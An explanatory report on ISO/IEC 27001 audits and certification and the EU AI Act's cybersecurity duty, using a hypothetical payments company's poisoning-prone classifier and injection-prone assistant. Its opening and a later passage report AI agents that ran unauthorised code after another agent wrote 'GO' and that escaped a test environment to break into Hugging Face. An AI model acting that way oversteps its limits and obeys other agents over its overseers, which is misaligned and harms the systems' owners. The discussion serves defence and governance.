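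Approval has to come from outside the agents' messages. OpenAI describes an agent that had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" on a shared message board. At the payments company, a refund program should accept approval only from an employee's authenticated account, even if the assistant's conversation appears to contain an approval.

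Limited privileges can't stop an agent that finds an unknown flaw in the system enforcing them, as happened in July. The company also needs isolation, so that getting past one barrier doesn't give an agent access to the whole network, and monitoring that can quickly suspend an agent's identity. Suspending an agent's identity is easier than suspending an employee's, because the agent won't object to waiting a few days.

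## Judging an audit, a certificate and legal compliance

The clerk at the payments company reported the 40 merchants, but nobody acted for weeks because no rule stated who had to answer such a ticket. An audit might have revealed the missing rule earlier. Auditors compare what an organisation has decided to do with what it does, and ISO/IEC 27001 requires the company to audit itself. Certification adds an outside auditor, but a certificate doesn't prove that a model is secure or that the company complies with the law.

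### Internal audit and management review

Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals. The auditor checks whether the ISMS meets the standard and the company's own requirements, and whether people follow it. The auditor must be impartial, so the data scientist who runs the weekly training shouldn't audit that work. A colleague from finance could do it with some preparation, or the company could hire an outside auditor.

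The internal auditor might check the access control entry in the Statement of Applicability, which gives March as the date for restricting access to the research cluster. If everyone in research can still read the weights in May, the auditor records a nonconformity, meaning a requirement that the company hasn't met. Under clause 10.2, the company then corrects the fault, looks for its cause, checks whether the same thing has happened elsewhere and later confirms that the correction worked. Finding out why nobody noticed the problem for two months is more useful than removing the access rights, which takes an afternoon.

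ISO/IEC 27007 gives guidance on planning and carrying out audits of an information security management system (ISMS). It adds ISMS-specific details to ISO 19011, the general guide to auditing management systems.

Under clause 9.3, top management reviews the ISMS, considering audit results, measurements, changes in the company's circumstances, and progress on treating risks. If managers learn that seven out of ten test poisonings still succeed, they can pay for better screening, slow down retraining or ask the risk owner to accept the higher risk. Only noting the figure doesn't manage the risk.

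### How certification works

ISO and IEC write the standards but don't certify anyone. Independent certification bodies audit companies in two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the main documents, including the scope and the Statement of Applicability, and judges whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff, examines records and watches people work to check whether the ISMS operates as described.

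A major nonconformity, such as never having carried out a risk assessment, prevents certification until the company has corrected it and the certification body has verified the correction. For a minor nonconformity, such as a single missing approval, a credible plan to correct it is usually enough. The certificate lasts three years. The dates and working days below are invented, but the proportions are typical.

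| Date | Audit | Auditor's time |
|---|---|---|
| February and April 2027 | Stages 1 and 2 | 12 days |
| By April 2028 | First surveillance audit, covering part of the ISMS | 4 days |
| By April 2029 | Second surveillance audit | 4 days |
| Before April 2030 | Recertification audit, covering the whole ISMS | 8 days |

In this example, the classifier changes about 52 times between one audit and the next.

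ISO/IEC 27006-1 sets requirements for certification bodies, including how competent their auditors must be and how they calculate audit time. Audit time depends largely on how many people work within the certified scope, so a company that includes its research department pays for a longer audit.

Anyone can issue a certificate, so a customer should also check the certification body's accreditation. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, assesses certification bodies against ISO/IEC 27006-1 and the more general ISO/IEC 17021-1. This oversight partly offsets a conflict of interest, since companies choose and pay the body that audits them. An accredited body also must not help a client build the ISMS that it will later certify.

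### What an auditor samples

An auditor with 12 days can't examine every record. To check how the payments company screens merchant feedback, the auditor might pick ten of the year's 52 training batches and ask to see the data owner's approval of each.

Suppose five batches went into training without approval. The chance that a random sample of ten misses all five is

(42 × 41 × 40 × 39 × 38) ÷ (52 × 51 × 50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.33

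so the auditor would overlook the problem about one time in three. If only one batch lacked approval, the auditor would overlook it four times out of five.

A larger sample would improve these odds, but even a complete set of signatures wouldn't show whether the data owner could recognise a false report.

An ISO/IEC 27001 audit examines the management system, so the standard doesn't require the auditor to attack a model. The auditor needs evidence that the company assesses its risks, applies the controls it has chosen and checks the results. A general security auditor is also unlikely to have the skills and computing time needed to poison a classifier.

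The company can still bring such tests into the audit by making them one of its own requirements. If its Statement of Applicability includes a monthly test poisoning, the auditor can ask for the last twelve results and what the company did about the bad ones. The company's staff still carry out the attack, but an outsider checks that they have kept doing so.

### Questions to ask about a certificate

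A customer of the payments company can learn a good deal from five questions.

| Question | A reassuring answer | An answer that needs a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| What does the scope statement cover? | Collecting and labelling data, and training, storing and operating the models | "The production platform", or only an office address |
| Which edition is it, and who issued it? | ISO/IEC 27001:2022, from an accredited body, less than three years ago | The 2013 edition, whose transition period ended in October 2025 |
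| What is in the Statement of Applicability? | Annex A controls and some for AI, with dates for those not yet in place | Annex A controls only |
| Are training and the weights inside the scope? | Yes, including the research cluster and checkpoints | Only the weights on the scoring servers |
| What did anyone test? | Recent attacks on the classifier, with results | "We are certified" |

The answers to the first two questions are on the certificate. Companies often keep the Statement of Applicability confidential because it lists missing controls, but many will show it to a customer who signs a confidentiality agreement. A supplier that refuses can still answer a narrow question, such as whether its controls include screening training data.

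A poor answer to the last question means that the customer has no evidence yet about the model. The certificate may still have value, because the question goes beyond certification.

### What two AI developers disclose

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the certification body Schellman had certified its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. Its public list of certifications that year also included ISO/IEC 27001:2022. OpenAI also listed ISO/IEC 27001 in 2025, for its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. A customer should ask both companies for their current certificates, because either may have since changed the scope of a certificate, or gained or lost one.

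Such lists give the edition and part of the scope. A business customer can check a list of products to see whether the certificate covers the service it buys, but the list doesn't show whether the certificate also covers training clusters, stored checkpoints or internal tests of unreleased models. A scope based on products can leave out test environments like the one from which agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

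Outsiders also can't see which controls a developer excluded, which records the auditor sampled or how many nonconformities the auditor found. Two developers with the same certificate may protect their weights very differently, and outsiders can't tell from the certificate which of RAND's five security levels either developer meets.

Both developers also listed SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm describes a company's controls and how the firm tested them. In a type 2 report, those tests cover several months. A customer can therefore learn more from the report than from a one-page certificate, though usually only after signing a confidentiality agreement. The firm tests the controls the company has described, so a SOC 2 report need not include an attack on a model either.

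### One certificate for two different models

Bezombes and colleagues point out that conformity with ISO/IEC 27001 is at the level of the organisation, whereas the relevant attacks, and the weaknesses they exploit, differ between kinds of system. The lack of evidence about particular models results from this difference, not from an oversight by auditors.

The payments company's certificate, for example, would cover both the classifier and the support assistant. The classifier's main dangers come from false feedback and from customers who copy it, while the assistant's come from instructions hidden in invoices. The company might protect the classifier well but let the assistant issue refunds without limit. An auditor who sampled mainly the classifier's records could find a well-run ISMS and never learn how much the assistant may pay out.

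For an analysis of one system, Bezombes and colleagues suggest ETSI TS 102 165-1, a method for analysing threats, vulnerabilities and risks, or ISO/IEC 15408, a set of criteria for evaluating the security of IT products. Unlike the certificate, an ISO/IEC 15408 evaluation concerns a particular product. But it works best for a product that stays the same for a while, and the company replaces its classifier every week. The company would probably do better to evaluate the training process thoroughly and run a short set of attacks on each new version.

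Evaluators also need suitable skills, but in 2023 Bezombes and colleagues found no standards for the competences and tools of people who assess whether AI systems conform to requirements.

### Whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches

Comparing the breach rates of certified and uncertified companies can make certification look more effective than it is, because careful companies are more likely to seek it. The table is based on 2,000 invented companies for which certification has no effect on the chance of a breach. That chance is 4 per cent a year for careful companies and 10 per cent for careless ones.

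| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies | 600 | 400 |
| Careless companies | 100 | 900 |
| Breaches in a year | 34 | 106 |
| Breach rate | 4.9% | 8.2% |

The certified companies have a 40 per cent lower breach rate, although the certificate did nothing.

Differences in detection can distort the comparison in the other direction. If the certified companies notice 90 per cent of their breaches and the uncertified companies only half, the recorded rates are 4.4 and 4.1 per cent, and certification appears to make breaches slightly more likely.

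The UK government reports that organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme covering five basic technical measures, make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims for cyber incidents. The measures may well explain part of the difference, because they block many common attacks. But certified organisations may also train their staff better or attract fewer attackers, so the figure doesn't show how much safer certification would make a careless organisation.

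A 2017 study in *MIS Quarterly* by Angst and colleagues instead followed more than 5,000 US hospitals over time, covering 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. It separated hospitals that had probably put security measures into practice from those that had probably adopted them largely for appearance. More security technology didn't reduce breaches by itself, but it was more effective in the first group. The division is uncertain because Angst and colleagues inferred it from characteristics such as size, age and ownership, without observing what staff did.

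Neither result is about ISO/IEC 27001. A convincing study of the standard's effect would follow companies from before certification to after it, and compare them with similar companies that were certified later. Even that comparison could mislead, because a company may seek a certificate because it has just had a breach, and its next few years would probably look better even without one.

Supporters of certification have a good, though limited, argument that a certificate still shows a working process. An outside auditor has checked that the company keeps a list of its assets, reviews access rights and follows up on faults, and the auditor will return within a year. After a poisoning attack, these routines make it much easier to find the affected model versions.

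The selection problem also matters less to a customer than to a researcher. In the invented example, a certified supplier has a 4.9 per cent chance of a breach and an uncertified one 8.2 per cent, so a customer who can't inspect its suppliers should prefer a certified one, even though the certificate only identifies companies that were already careful. This advantage shrinks if every large customer starts to demand a certificate, because careless companies will then get one too.

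### The cybersecurity duty in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Article 15(5) also requires them to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, evasion, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model.

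This duty applies to the machine-learning system itself, unlike the requirements of ISO/IEC 27001. The provider is the party that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A provider could run an excellent ISMS and still break the law by selling a high-risk model that anyone can poison.

The European Union has postponed these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed linking their start to the availability of harmonised standards and other support, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The amending regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. As National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains, it applies the duties from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex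 I, such as medical devices.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* adds that the Act applies to high-risk systems in service before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though the rules differ for public authorities. Retraining the same design weekly probably wouldn't count, but switching to a different kind of model might.

The fraud classifier is probably not a high-risk system. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud. The support assistant is subject to a lighter duty, in force since August 2026, to tell users that they are dealing with AI. However, if the company reused its payment data in a model that decides which cardholders may pay in instalments, that model would be a credit-scoring system, and Article 15 would apply to it from December 2027.

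### What prEN 18282 contains

Article 15 doesn't specify how to test for poisoning or how much resistance is enough. At the Commission's request, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have drafted a standard meant to fill in this detail, prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists Patrick Bezombes, first author of the 2023 report for ENISA, as a convenor among the experts involved.

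A provider following the draft works through steps that resemble a risk assessment under ISO/IEC 27001. The provider describes the system's circumstances and assets, identifies AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats, and determines which risks are relevant. It then selects measures, tests them and documents the result. This work feeds into the risk management system that the Act requires for the whole AI system, because the draft doesn't set up a separate one.

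For each main kind of attack, the measures come under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. For the instalment model, limiting reports from new merchants would help prevent poisoning, and comparing each new version with the last would help detect it. If a poisoned version got through, the company would respond by taking it out of service and resolve the problem by retraining on clean data. Limiting how much credit the model can approve without a person's consent would control the damage.

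"Control" has a narrower meaning here than in ISO/IEC 27001, where it covers any measure that changes a risk, including preventive ones. A company using both documents should state which meaning it intends, or an auditor may look for the screening of training data in the wrong list.

| | ISO/IEC 27001 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | An organisation's ISMS | A high-risk AI system throughout its life |
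| Ordinary security, such as passwords and server updates | Included | Outside the scope |
| Attacks on models | Only if the organisation's risk assessment finds them | Named in the text, with measures for each |
| Tests of the model | The organisation decides | A clause on testing, including resistance to poisoning, evasion, data leaks and attacks by a red team |
| Place of the ISMS | The subject of the standard | A recommendation in an informative annex |

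A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The testing clause also covers how much the attacker is assumed to know and which events in a system's life call for a new test. The choice of events largely determines the cost for a company that retrains every week.

The draft promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. This would be an important difference from ISO/IEC 27001, under which an organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. But techniques aren't equally mature for every kind of system, and the draft allows for this. A provider that can't reasonably use one technique may choose another if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. Two providers could therefore both comply while offering rather different protection, and a regulator would have to read their justifications.

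prEN 18282 makes no other standard compulsory for its users, so a provider could follow it without an ISMS. In practice this would be unwise. The draft leaves out ordinary security because other standards cover it, yet an intruder with a stolen administrator password can replace the model that the provider has so carefully tested. The connection with the ISO/IEC 27000 family is mainly one of vocabulary. The draft takes its definitions of attack, confidentiality and availability from the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, most of whose definitions the 2026 edition has dropped, and adapts its definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090.

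Coverage of language models is thin. The section on threats to generative AI is about a page at most, while data poisoning gets roughly two. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that the January version was drafted too early to include recent catalogues of attacks on agents. They argue that any standard for the cybersecurity duty must address limiting an agent's privileges outside the language model, as the payments company does with its refund program. They base this on the law rather than the draft's wording, which was still confidential. They assign the duty to Article 15(4), but the draft names Article 15(5).

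The text of prEN 18282 may still change. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry from the Serbian standards body ISS, lists the European public enquiry as running from 7 May to 6 July 2026. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the standard as under development. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for the standards that support the Act.

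To meet that target, the two organisations had a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, in which case comments from the enquiry are not addressed until the next edition. A first edition could therefore go into use with faults that reviewers had already pointed out. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, shows that the process has also drawn criticism for its lack of openness.

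### Presumption of conformity

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means a regulator treats its product as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains the presumption this way for another EU law. The provider doesn't have to use the standard, but if it doesn't, it must show in another way that its measures are good enough.

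A standard creates a presumption of conformity under the AI Act only if the Commission requested it and published its reference in the *Official Journal of the European Union*. The presumption extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. A provider gets no presumption from following a draft, however closely.

On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced the reference to EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management for providers of high-risk AI. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* describes it as the first harmonised standard in that field. The standard concerns Article 17, as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, so a provider can't use it to show that a model resists poisoning under Article 15.

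ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't give the presumption of conformity either. It isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act, and it sets requirements for an organisation, while Article 15 sets them for the AI system. ISO/IEC 27090 is closer to Article 15 because it covers attacks on AI, but it gives advice rather than requirements, and no reference to it has been published under the Act. ETSI EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but that isn't enough on its own to give the presumption.

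Under Article 42 of the Act, a certificate from an EU cybersecurity certification scheme can also create a presumption of compliance with the cybersecurity requirements it covers, if the Commission has published the scheme's reference in the *Official Journal*. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate doesn't come from such a scheme.

The payments company would assess its instalment model itself, because the Act doesn't require an outside body to assess credit-scoring models. Its ISMS would still save it a lot of work, because the lineage records, the risk owner's decisions and the results of the test poisonings could go into the technical documentation as evidence. A regulator would learn very little about the model from the certificate.
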